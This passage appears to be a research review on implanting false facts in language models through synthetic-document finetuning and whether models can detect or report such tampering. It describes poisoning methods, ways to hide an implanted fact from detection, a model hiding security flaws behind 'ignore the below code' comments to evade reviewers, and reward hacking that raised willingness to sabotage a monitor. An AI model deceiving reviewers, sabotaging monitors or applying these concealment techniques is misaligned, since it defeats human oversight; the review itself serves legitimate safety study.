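Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model that writes out its reasoning before answering would catch such contradictions for itself. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason this way: two before-cutoff events, two subtle claims and two egregious ones. To lengthen its reasoning, they asked for up to 30 steps of thought, for increasingly rigorous analysis, or for anything from five seconds to a simulated working day of thinking aloud. They also forced an exact length by cutting the reasoning off or preventing it from stopping. In every case, they prompted the model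 to question how reliable its knowledge was and look for contradictions.

No method consistently reduced belief in the false fact with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and past that length the model only repeated itself. It changed sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the false fact was egregious, but towards the falsehood if it was more plausible.

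In one response about cakes, Qwen mentioned that 350°F was common advice, considered both temperatures, and settled on 450°F. The true figure had survived the finetuning and the model recalled it, but had no reason to prefer the older memory to the newer one. It treated 350°F as a popular opinion about baking rather than a sign that someone had altered its knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training in reasoning may not reward models for criticizing their own firmly held beliefs. If so, different training could change the result. The limit of 1,200 tokens is also short compared with the reasoning that many current models do, and Qwen's tendency to repeat itself is weak evidence of how a model that can use more tokens well would behave.

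Larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones across the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen families, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which the researchers had to train on synthetic conversations instead of documents. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that belief in egregious facts was roughly constant from Claude Haiku 3 to the newer version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Larger models probably learn more from the same number of documents, which would offset any greater ability to recognize that the documents are false. All these models are much less capable than the leading ones of late 2026, so the trend may not have continued.

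### Knowing that the method exists

A model might be more suspicious of implanted facts if it knew about synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the method used to implant them. Slocum and colleagues tested this using Wang and colleagues' description of SDF, with references to the test facts removed. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of the description before implanting the false facts. For another set, they implanted the facts first and put the description in the system prompt. Neither approach reduced the models' belief in the false facts.

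Samuel Marks, who helped lead both projects, has given a similar account of the earlier experiments. When the researchers told a model that they had used the technique and asked it to answer according to what was really true, it could not identify which of its beliefs had been inserted and still answered from them. Marks was replying to a critic who expected the false facts to be a surface layer, like slogans Soviet party members could recite without believing. Marks thought the evidence could still go either way.

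General knowledge of the method gives so little help because a model that learns that someone has altered one of its facts has reason to trust all of them slightly less, but no reason to single out the cake temperature. If it suspected every fact equally, its flags would not help identify the altered one. To do that, it would need some trace of how it learned the temperature, or a conflict with other knowledge that it could recognise as a conflict.

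The documents themselves might have supplied such a clue. Before training on them, Llama rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic when asked how realistic they looked. Training on them still changed its answers. Afterwards, Llama rated the same documents as more realistic than before, and in some cases as more realistic than ordinary web text. Apparently, either the model did not apply its ability to recognise machine-written text to what it was learning, or recognising the text did not stop the learning.

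### Where the false facts fail

Egregiously false facts are an exception to these results. Wang and colleagues taught Claude Haiku 3.5 that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. The model used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but chose the square law when it was given descriptions of both and asked to reason about which was more likely to be true. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the model also used the cubic law in problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that presented it as fact.

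The strictest test that Wang and colleagues used asked the model to compare two full descriptions, and on this test the model's belief in the implanted facts fell steadily as they became less plausible. The model can therefore still reject an egregious falsehood, but a routine question does not prompt it to do so. For example, a student who asks for help with an orbit would get the false cubic law without a warning.

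Wang and colleagues found an even sharper split between behaviour and judgement when they tested whether a false belief could expose a malicious model. They implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", then told the model to hide security flaws in its code. The model sometimes added the comments, as if relying on the claim to escape notice. But when it compared the true and false versions directly, it almost never judged the claim to be true. Adding the comments may not require much belief. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect on the model's code, and adding a comment had no downside for a model told to deceive.

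These rejections fall short as self-reports in one respect. A model can reject a cubic law of gravity using only its remaining knowledge of physics, and an unaltered copy would reject it too. The altered model recovers the true fact without detecting that it would have used the false one a moment earlier, or that the false one came from later training. For an event before the training cutoff, such as the Kansas vote, the model can't work out the right answer from theory. It would have to recognise the stored claim itself as suspect, which it usually fails to do.

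### Pretending to believe

These tests might also be misleading because an SDF model may have learned to act as though the claim were true without believing it. If so, the experiments would show only that the model keeps acting this way when challenged, and it might still reject the claim under the right conditions.

An independent critic showed that a model can pass the early tests by pretending, so passing them doesn't rule out pretence. The critic instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar, which is false. With no change to its weights, the model scored 100% on all four of the belief tests that Wang and colleagues had used. The score stayed close to 100% when the critic added a warning that the model had been finetuned on something false.

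Slocum and colleagues ran a similar control and got a different result. Their model that was told to pretend did well on direct questions but poorly when it was also told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas the SDF models largely kept to their facts. The critic tested a single fact and worded the prompts differently. The results may therefore differ because of how a model responds to conflicting instructions to pretend and to be sceptical, which have no one obviously correct response.

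For a better comparison, Slocum and colleagues devised situations in which a false answer would cause real harm, assuming that a model trained to be harmless would then stop pretending. On subtle facts and events before the training cutoff, the pretending model reverted to the truth much more often than the SDF model did. This is good evidence that SDF does more than teach a role, at least for plausible claims. It is not conclusive, since models sometimes stay in character even when the result is harmful. The critic tried a similar test with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. Neither finetuning nor pretending produced high scores, but finetuning had not implanted the claim well.

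Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes to the model's hidden states, to look for evidence that does not depend on its written answers. They report that prompting does not truly change what a model believes, while SDF often does.

### What later training brings out

A model can pass all these tests and still learn from later training as if the implanted belief were absent. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found this with a belief about reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. Models that learn to reward hack in training can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users or cooperating with malicious ones. Earlier work had found that if the training prompt describes the hacking as acceptable, the model still learns to hack but mostly does not develop the other misbehavior.

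Jose and Stastny asked whether a model that already believed hacking to be acceptable would be protected without the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. This was about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each fact. The implanting seemed to work. The model expressed the belief far more than the original did when asked directly, in related tasks, after adversarial prompts and in debate. It also judged examples of its own hacking more favourably.

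The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model learned to hack and became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score from ten measures of bad behaviour, where higher is worse, its four training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. Models with the reassuring prompt scored about as well as models that had never learned to hack.

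The documents alone made the model more willing to sabotage a monitoring system, before any reinforcement learning. But the two groups still differed when Jose and Stastny left out the sabotage measure. It is also unlikely that the documents were too weak to affect later learning. In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these documents judged actions this way much more often after it learned to hack, although learning to hack did not have this effect on the original model.

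Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association between ideas but does not easily override an old one. Pretraining had presumably linked reward hacking with bad character, and the documents changed the model's statements about hacking without breaking that link. They may even have strengthened it by mentioning the two together so often. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical later training adopted different values depending on which synthetic documents they had been trained on first. This is consistent with the conclusion that SDF can create new associations.

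It is unclear how far this result applies to ordinary facts. The claim that reward hacking is acceptable is as much a value judgement as a factual claim, and a model could sincerely believe it while later training still strengthened bad habits for other reasons. The experiment also used only one model and one set of coding problems. A comparable test for the cake temperature would train the model on another task and check whether what it learned relied on an oven temperature of 450°F or 350°F.

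The result weakens the case for treating consistent answers as proof of a deep change. It also gives an unexpected reason to doubt self-reports. The model endorsed the new belief under pressure, while something that shaped its learning still followed the old association. The model gave no sign of being able to report that influence, and as far as the tests could show, it had no hidden doubt that a better question could have drawn out.

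### Whether to call it belief

Some of the disagreement is about what "belief" means. Wang and colleagues loosely define it as behaving consistently with a claim. Under that definition, the model given the cubic law of gravity believes the law in some contexts but not in others.

Before these experiments, Peter Hase and colleagues had argued in 2024 that research on editing models rests on the unproven assumption that a model has beliefs someone can edit. A language model learns to continue text by many writers who disagree with one another, so it may be closer to a simulator of many speakers than to a single speaker with settled opinions. On that view, finetuning might change which speaker the model imitates by default, and there would be no clear answer to what the model itself believes.

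Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, also in 2024, proposed that to count as a belief, an internal representation should be accurate, coherent with the model's other representations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. They apply the accuracy standard to the representations as a whole, so a few errors, such as implanted falsehoods, need not violate it. Coherence and use are harder for the implanted facts to satisfy. Qwen's answers recognized 350°F as common advice and accommodated it alongside 450°F, while Haiku used the cubic law in calculations but did not uphold it in a direct comparison.

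Slocum and colleagues, who cite both works among their influences, try to make progress without settling this by measuring belief depth. They treat belief as a matter of degree, so the same model can have a deep belief about a vote in Kansas and a shallow one about gravity. This seems a sensible way to compare methods, and it explains why prompting and SDF can look alike on one test and very different on another. But the measure is limited by the challenges it includes. Reward hacking shows that a claim can pass all the behavioural challenges and still fail one that nobody had thought to add.

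Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter challenge that bears more directly on self-reports. Researchers would train a model to tell implanted falsehoods from true beliefs, rather than asking it to find its false beliefs unaided, and then test it on facts outside that training. If it succeeded, it must already have had some usable sign of the difference, and its earlier failures would show only that it had not learned to use that sign. If it failed, the simplest explanation would be that it had no such sign to report.

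## Whether training stores where, when and with what warning a claim was read

People who doubt something they remember can often recall where they learned it, roughly when, or that a friend told them at the time not to believe it. A model could check a fact this way only if training had stored such details in its weights along with the claim. The pretraining loss doesn't generally reward keeping these details, but it doesn't rule it out. Researchers have looked for traces of warnings, of the order in which a model learned things, and of its sources.

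### Warnings in the training text

Slocum and colleagues put notices on the documents they used to implant false facts. One notice, at the top of every document, labelled the text as synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false story and identified its untrue parts. Both notices lowered belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did no better. When the researchers trained on conversations instead of documents, a notice in the user's message or in the reply again lowered belief only in egregious facts.

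When asked whether a document with such a notice was trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the content was false, but they still learned the more plausible claims. Llama could also recognise, when asked, that the documents looked machine-written, and this did not stop it from learning such claims either.

This may be because models are trained to predict text. A notice that is the same on every document takes little learning to predict. The hundreds of words after it still give 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake, and the model has to predict those words whether or not a notice came first.

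In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tested stronger notices on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. Each document came with emphatic warnings, before and after the text, that nothing in it had happened. Some documents contained the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and others described people and things that do not exist.

Penman also tried leaving out the notices and changing the learning process instead. A set of small neural networks, which Penman calls Goggles, adjusts the weight updates while the model trains on a document. To build them, Penman told a copy of the model that certain documents were fictional and recorded how it answered questions about them. Penman then trained the Goggles until a model that learned through them gave similar answers without being told the documents were fictional. The Goggles also worked on documents not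 used to build them. The table shows how often the trained models treated the claims as false.

| Subject of the documents | No notice | Notices before and after | No notice, with Goggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic win | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The notices made no consistent difference. The 30% for the dentist varied widely between runs, so it is weak evidence that notices do harm. Their lack of effect on the Sheeran claim is more surprising, because that claim seems about as implausible as the egregious facts for which Slocum and colleagues' notices did help. The two studies used models of different sizes and measured belief differently, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

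The last column shows that a model's weights can hold a claim together with a usable warning. In another version, Penman built Goggles that attributed the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The resulting model named this origin in 79% of the answers in which it rejected a claim about the dentist. The figure for Sheeran was 10%, on a set of questions that did not all bring up the claim, and the model never mentioned it on neutral questions.

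That is very close to the self-report that models with implanted facts otherwise fail to give. But the model did not detect anything itself, since Penman had to know which documents were false to send them through the Goggles. Someone who wanted to deceive the model would not use the Goggles. They also stopped working when the model learned at a slower rate than the one Penman had used to build them.

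### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one change to the training that stopped their models from believing any of the false facts. They trained the models on conversations in which the system prompt gave the full false story, labelled it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. They then asked their usual questions without the system prompt. A similar instruction at the top of documents was less effective. It prevented belief in egregious false facts and substantially lowered belief when the model had to compare full descriptions of the true and false versions, but it did not stop the model from learning plausible false facts.

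They hypothesize that training changed a part of the model that plays roles and left alone the part that answers truthfully, but they did not test this by looking inside the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests another mechanism, based on experiments with traits such as answering in Spanish. If the model is instructed to show the trait during training, it already does so to some degree, so training has less to change. The model may also learn to show the trait only when something like that instruction is present.

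This would mean the model could copy a false fact, such as 450°F, from the system prompt and had little need to store it. Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer notice also summarised the false story but did not protect the model.

A model that does not believe a false claim it was trained on has not necessarily stored a warning about it. Slocum and colleagues measured whether the model believed the claims after this training, but not whether it could report that it had practised pretending that cakes bake at 450°F.

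### When the model learned something

Implanted facts are normally added after pretraining, so a model that could tell recent learning from old would have some reason to suspect what it learned recently. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for a signal of when something was learned by controlling the order in which a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, learned about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string so that the model could not draw on what it knew about the person from pretraining. They then divided the people into six groups and trained the model on questions and answers about one group at a time.

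Afterwards they asked about each string in wording the model had not seen in this training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its hidden states before it answered. They averaged the hidden states for each of the six groups and found a direction along which the averages lined up in the order of training. The direction was nearly the same in four runs with different strings, which suggests that it already existed in the pretrained model.

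A linear probe could tell the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy (guessing would give 50%) on strings it had not been trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially the early ones. When the model had learned all six groups mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than guessing.

The model could also learn to report the order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model that had been trained on two groups of strings, one after the other, and finetuned it to report which stage a string came from. It was right 79.8% of the time on strings left out of this finetuning. So a model can report when in training it saw an item, even if the finetuning did not include the answer for that item. The researchers do not claim that models use this information without being trained to, and leave open whether models ever can.

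An accuracy of 80% is also less useful when implanted facts are rare. If the model mislabels recent and older facts at the same rate, the label "recent" multiplies the odds that a fact is recent by about four. If 1% of the model's facts are recent, only about 4% of the facts it labels "recent" would be.

The signal is probably not a record of when learning took place. A record of the first encounter should stay the same whatever the model learns later, but when the researchers retrained the model on one of the old groups, that group moved to the most recent position. Sometimes later groups moved with it and their order reversed. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it towards the recent end, so the signal depends on the amount of training as well as its timing. Strings the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent ones, which suggests that the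 signal is related to familiarity.

Recency does not fully explain how the probe tells the groups apart either. After the six stages, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes on all the groups mixed together, so that every group was equally recent. The probe's accuracy in telling the first group from the last fell to about 63% but stayed above chance.

They also checked whether the probe was just detecting confidence, since a model might be more confident about what it learned last. They selected early and late examples that matched on seven measures of the model's output, such as how spread out its probabilities were, and trained new probes on them. They then did the same with six measures of the hidden states, such as their overall size. In both cases, the new probes were about as accurate at most word positions as probes trained on a random selection of the same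 size. The signal therefore seems to be a by-product of learning, reflecting a mix of recency, amount of training and perhaps other things. It can still be useful, as the trained reports show, but it will mislead whenever the model has recently been trained a lot on an old fact.

For altered facts, one of the study's smaller experiments matters more than its main result. Every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each, so the model might learn a person's birth date in the first and occupation in the second. Probes then identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they did no better than chance.

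The implanted cake temperature resembles this case, because text about cakes appears throughout pretraining and only the 450°F is new. The strong signal applies to names that appeared in a single training stage, so a model should detect more easily that it recently learned about an invented person than that a familiar fact was recently changed. The study did not include facts that contradicted earlier ones, and its largest model had 8 billion parameters.

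Training order would help even less with superseded facts. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so a model may train on a page from 2015 after one from 2022, and the claim it learned last is not necessarily the most current.

### Whether a reliable source leaves a mark

A model could learn more from text that looks trustworthy without storing a record of the source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which shares two authors with *Fresh in Memory*. They again replaced the names of famous people with random strings, and trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on short definitions that each linked a string to a person. In the definition "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, "xyz" stands for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a tag that represents the source.

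There were two such tags. The training data also contained questions and answers about the people, which always agreed with definitions that carried one tag and always contradicted definitions that carried the other. In a second stage, the model saw only new definitions, with no questions to show whether they were right. It still answered later questions better when the new definition carried the tag that had been reliable, although nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs.

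When the tag was a nearly perfect guide to reliability, it even outweighed the evidence, and the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. But the tag's reliability may not fully explain the results. When asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

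They then used probes to test whether the model still held the tag when it answered a question about the string. The probes could not detect which tag a definition had carried, or even whether the string had been defined. This suggests that a model can learn more from one source than another and later have no accessible record of which source it learned from, though a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing.

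The probes succeeded when the definitions put the tag after the string, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". This fits how training works, because the model has to predict the tag from the string only when the tag comes after it, and so learns to link the string to the tag.

Slocum and colleagues found no comparable effect of credibility on implanted facts. The model's belief stayed the same whether their documents cited well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic. Perhaps credibility mattered so little because the documents all agreed with one another. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models do prefer sources that seem more credible when a prompt contains conflicting ones, which the model can compare directly.

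### Training a model to name its source

Researchers can train a model to cite the documents it learned from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people its own identifier and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on them. They then used half of the documents to teach the model to answer questions and give the identifier of the supporting document, and tested it on the other half.

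Whether this worked depended on where the identifier was placed. The model performed poorly on the documents in the test half when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly. The identifiers contained letters from the surnames of the people in the document, which made them easier to guess, but the figure was still 39.8% with random numbers. Repeating the identifier lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

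Khalifa and colleagues suggest that an identifier at the end of a document teaches the model to connect it with the whole document, whereas a question gives the model only one fact to start from. Placing the identifier after each sentence teaches the model to connect it with that sentence's fact. Penman's notices also came at the end of each document, which may partly explain why they had so little effect.

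Repeating the identifier was not enough for real text. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, using document titles as identifiers. On questions about the scientific papers, 2.4% of the model's citations were right when the title came at the end of each passage and 2.5% when it followed each fact. This rose to 32.6% when the training also included machine-written exercises in which the model had to recall facts from a title and the title from a fact.

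A further test using only the invented documents shows that a model can store a source and still be unable to use it. The first column gives the share of documents whose title the model could name after seeing the full text. The second shows how often it could name the right title after answering a question.

| Training | From the full document | From its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title at the end | 27% | 8% |
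| The same, with more repetition | 75% | 6% |
| With the exercises | 95% | 54% |

With more repetition, the model learned which title belonged to which text, but it could not name the title when given a single fact. The exercises helped it do both. About 40% of its citations were correct even when many other titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the right one did, so the exercises taught it more than how to guess a likely title.

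Ordinary pretraining seems to leave little of this ability. GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers but cited none of them correctly. On questions about Wikipedia, 23% of its citations supported the claim, but Wikipedia titles are easier to guess because they are usually the name of the subject. The test was harder for GPT-4.1 than for the trained models, because it could write any title while they chose from a list of real ones. GPT-4.1 also dates from 2025, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models cite better after the exercises.

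A model that could cite its training text would help users spot outdated facts. If it named the page where it learned that Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania, a user could look up the page's date. Citations would help less with altered facts, because a model learns a source's title the same way it learns anything else. Someone who implants a false baking temperature could also train the model to attribute it to a respected cookbook.

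## Asking a model to name what was changed in it

Most tests of an implanted fact challenge a particular claim, such as the 450°F baking temperature, to see whether the model will retract it. Users rarely know which claim to challenge, so it would be more useful if a model could name the false claim after learning that someone had recently trained it on one.

Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic documents could, when asked, name the implanted fact on some topics. They counted how often a reply contained specific information about the fact, which is a generous standard. One implanted claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won a unanimous vote at the US drug regulator. The real approval was controversial, and the drug later came off the market. When told that some of its recent training was false, one model replied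 that it was hard to say what was false without more details, then listed areas where errors were likely. The first was new medical research, with Relyvrio as the example, and the second was computer chip specifications. The model named the right drug but didn't say that anything it had learned about the drug was wrong.

### The same question about a true claim

Slocum and colleagues also told models that their recent training had contained something true, and asked them to name it. The models mentioned the implanted fact about as often as when the researchers said the training had contained something false. Their answers therefore supplied a topic but no information about whether the claim was true.

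The researchers attribute this to salience, which is how readily a topic comes up in a model's output, whether or not the model treats the claim as true. They measured it with questions that had little to do with the implanted fact. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, a model brought up Relyvrio. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it invented a doctor who was reviewing the Relyvrio results. A model that mentions the drug in answers like these will probably also mention it when asked about its training.

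Such a reply could still be useful to an investigator, because if a model keeps returning to one topic for no apparent reason, someone may have trained it heavily on that topic. But training a model on accurate documents about a new drug would presumably make that drug just as salient, so the model might name a true fact when asked for a false one.

### What makes the topic come up

If salience explains the answers, changing how often the topic comes up should change how often models name it, even if their belief in the claim stays the same. Slocum and colleagues found this with two measures meant to keep models from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations: mixing in ordinary web pages and adding a fixed tag to the synthetic documents. The web pages made the models name the fact less often.

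The tag worked even better. The researchers left it out of the loss, so the model learned to continue with the implanted fact after seeing the tag, but not to write the tag itself. Users' questions don't contain the tag, so the topic mostly stayed out of the answers. With both measures, the models could almost never name what they had been taught, but their belief in it was not much weaker. This is hard to explain if the models had been naming the fact by detecting that it was false, since it was still false.

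A second language model, which didn't know the topic, talked with the altered model for four turns and tried to help it work out what had changed. These conversations led to accurate identifications more often than a single question did. That may also be an effect of salience, because a longer conversation gives the topic more chances to appear and the interviewer a chance to notice it.

When asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, models also often stated the implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues found that words expressing surprise were much more common in their synthetic documents than in ordinary web text. The models had probably learned to associate the fact with such words, and the question contained one, so their answers may not show that they recognised the claim as odd. The researchers advise anyone who builds altered models for testing to keep this language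 out of the training documents, though someone who wanted to hide an alteration could do the same.

### Traces of finetuning in hidden states

Salience also shows up inside a model, even while it reads text on other subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 finetuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each one, and the original it came from, on 10,000 pieces of general training text. They recorded the hidden states at a middle layer for the first five tokens and computed, for each position,

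δ = the average, over texts, of (hidden state after finetuning − hidden state before)

Since the texts had nothing to do with the finetuning topic, δ might have been meaningless. To interpret it, the researchers inserted it into the hidden states of a prompt that leads a model to name whatever word a state represents. Depending on the model and the kind of finetuning, 20% to 80% of the 20 most likely words were related to the topic. They also added a multiple of δ to the hidden states while a model was writing. A small Gemma model with the false baking facts, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, began to write about methods for baking cakes.

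Minder and colleagues then gave these results to GPT-5, let it send five prompts to the original and finetuned models, and asked it to work out the purpose of the finetuning. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. It gave a detailed and largely correct account for 30% of the models with the results and 1% without them. The trace therefore reveals the topic of the documents, such as cake baking, much better than it reveals what they claimed, such as a wrong baking temperature.

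The researchers suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. All the finetuning documents share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the hidden state that lies along δ with the original model's version. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two became better at predicting general text, which suggests that the bias towards the subject had helped with the documents and hurt elsewhere.

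Mixing in general text reduced the trace, as it had reduced the tendency to name the fact. One piece of general text for every ten synthetic documents reduced it greatly, and with equal numbers GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the topic. The models' belief in the facts also fell, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace. One false claim among many unrelated true ones would therefore probably be very hard to find with this method. The method also needs a copy of the original model for comparison, which a model answering a user's question doesn't have.

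### Noticing a concept added to the hidden states

A temporary change ought to be easier for a model to notice, because the rest of its processing is normal. In concept injection experiments, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden states after a request to talk about a certain word and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting pattern to the model's hidden states while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A reply counted only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

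Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time, but the released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so a positive report was good evidence that a thought had been injected. Lindsey also found that the injections did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

The model rarely identified the injected concept unless Lindsey told it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the share of positive replies rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Models that had only been pretrained reported an injection no more often when there was one than when there was none.

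Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found an even stronger effect of the prompt in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. Any evidence therefore had to come from the model's cache of earlier states. The average probability of a "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added a text that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's results, the average rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

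A model can contain a strong sign of a change that its answer barely reflects. After an injection, the researchers converted the hidden states near the end of the network directly into word probabilities. The probability of "yes" was close to 100%, but the last two or three layers then lowered it.

The meaning of this sign is less clear. Injections hardly affected the model's answers to plain factual questions. But on questions it tended to get wrong anyway, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, this shift was larger than the one on the question about injection. General confusion can't explain all of these results, since the model also identified some of the injected concepts from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it almost always recognised "programming" but never "cats" or "bread".

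In another test, more directly relevant to implanted facts, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told the model, wrongly, that someone had finetuned its weights towards a concept. With the explanatory text, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 70% when the prompt correctly described the injection and 50% for guessing. When the model answered yes to the false description, it was reacting to a real change but agreeing with the wrong account of it. A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient, gave 68% accuracy without any explanatory text. These models may be detecting that a concept is unusually prominent, whatever the cause. The best prompt also varies between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory text reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

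An injected concept stands out because it doesn't fit the conversation. The false baking temperature is part of the model's weights in every conversation, so the model has no normal state to compare it with. A model's success at detecting injected concepts is therefore weak evidence that it could notice an implanted fact.

### Noticing tampered words

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, changed models' words instead of their hidden states. Whenever a model wrote "the" in an answer, the test replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from there. The test used 100 simple questions and 19 open models with about 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Cetoli didn't ask the models whether they had noticed anything, because models are biased towards answering yes to such questions. Instead, three of the 19 models read the replies and voted on whether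 each one contained a remark about the odd word.

The rate of such remarks ranged from 1% to 46%. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. Models that commented on the word usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B claimed it had been trying to be playful, and Qwen2.5 14B blamed a typo in the user's question.

In all 19 models, the words after a substitution were less predictable to the model than those in an unaltered answer. Cetoli concludes that every model registers the interference internally, even when its reply doesn't mention it. But an out-of-place word like "scarf" would make the text less predictable to any reader, so this shows that the text had become strange, not that the model had detected tampering. The size of the effect also didn't predict which models would comment on the substitution. It was largest in gpt-oss-20B, which remarked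 on the odd word in 13% of replies, and much smaller in Qwen2.5 14B, which did so in 46%.

The test was also unusually hard, because the substitutions continued while the model tried to explain them. One model wrote that "Lantern is replaced with lantern", since each "the" it produced turned into "lantern". None of the models was a leading one, and Cetoli limited replies to 256 tokens. Even so, the invented explanations show that a model can detect a problem in its output and still give a confident, wrong account of the cause, which is a reason to be cautious about self-reports in general.

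The bias towards yes also affects how to read the results on implanted facts. Telling a model that it was recently finetuned on false information can lead it to name a fact as false, whether or not it has any evidence. An untouched model told the same thing would probably name some too, so researchers have to compare the two models' answers.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

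A model may not need special access to its own state to report on it accurately, since an outsider with the same information might do as well. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, finetuned models to predict their own behaviour and concluded that they do have privileged access, meaning knowledge of themselves that nobody could infer from their training data. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached the opposite conclusion about grammar. They compared models' stated judgements of sentences with the probabilities the models gave those sentences, and found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this research and calls the overall evidence mixed.

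The results may be mixed partly because a model can learn something well enough to act on it before it can report it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had random preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa minds a noisy washing machine. The training never stated these preferences or taught the model to report them. The researchers measured the correlation between the model's choices and the intended preferences, and between its reports and its choices, where 1 is perfect.

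| | Early in training | After three times as much training |
|---|---|---|
| Choices match the intended preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports match the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model made good choices while its reports were still poor. Atkinson and colleagues removed the added weights one layer at a time and found that the model with accurate reports stored the preferences five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the information has to be in place before the layers that put it into words. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that otherwise never learned to report accurately did much better when they limited training to its first 10 to 20 layers.

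If implanted facts behave in the same way, a failed self-report could mean that the relevant information is in the wrong place, not that it is missing. The comparison is limited, because the model was reporting what it had learned about fictional characters, and the preferences were neither true nor false. A model can also easily state an implanted fact, but it can't report that the fact is false or that someone added it.

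### Training a model to report its changes

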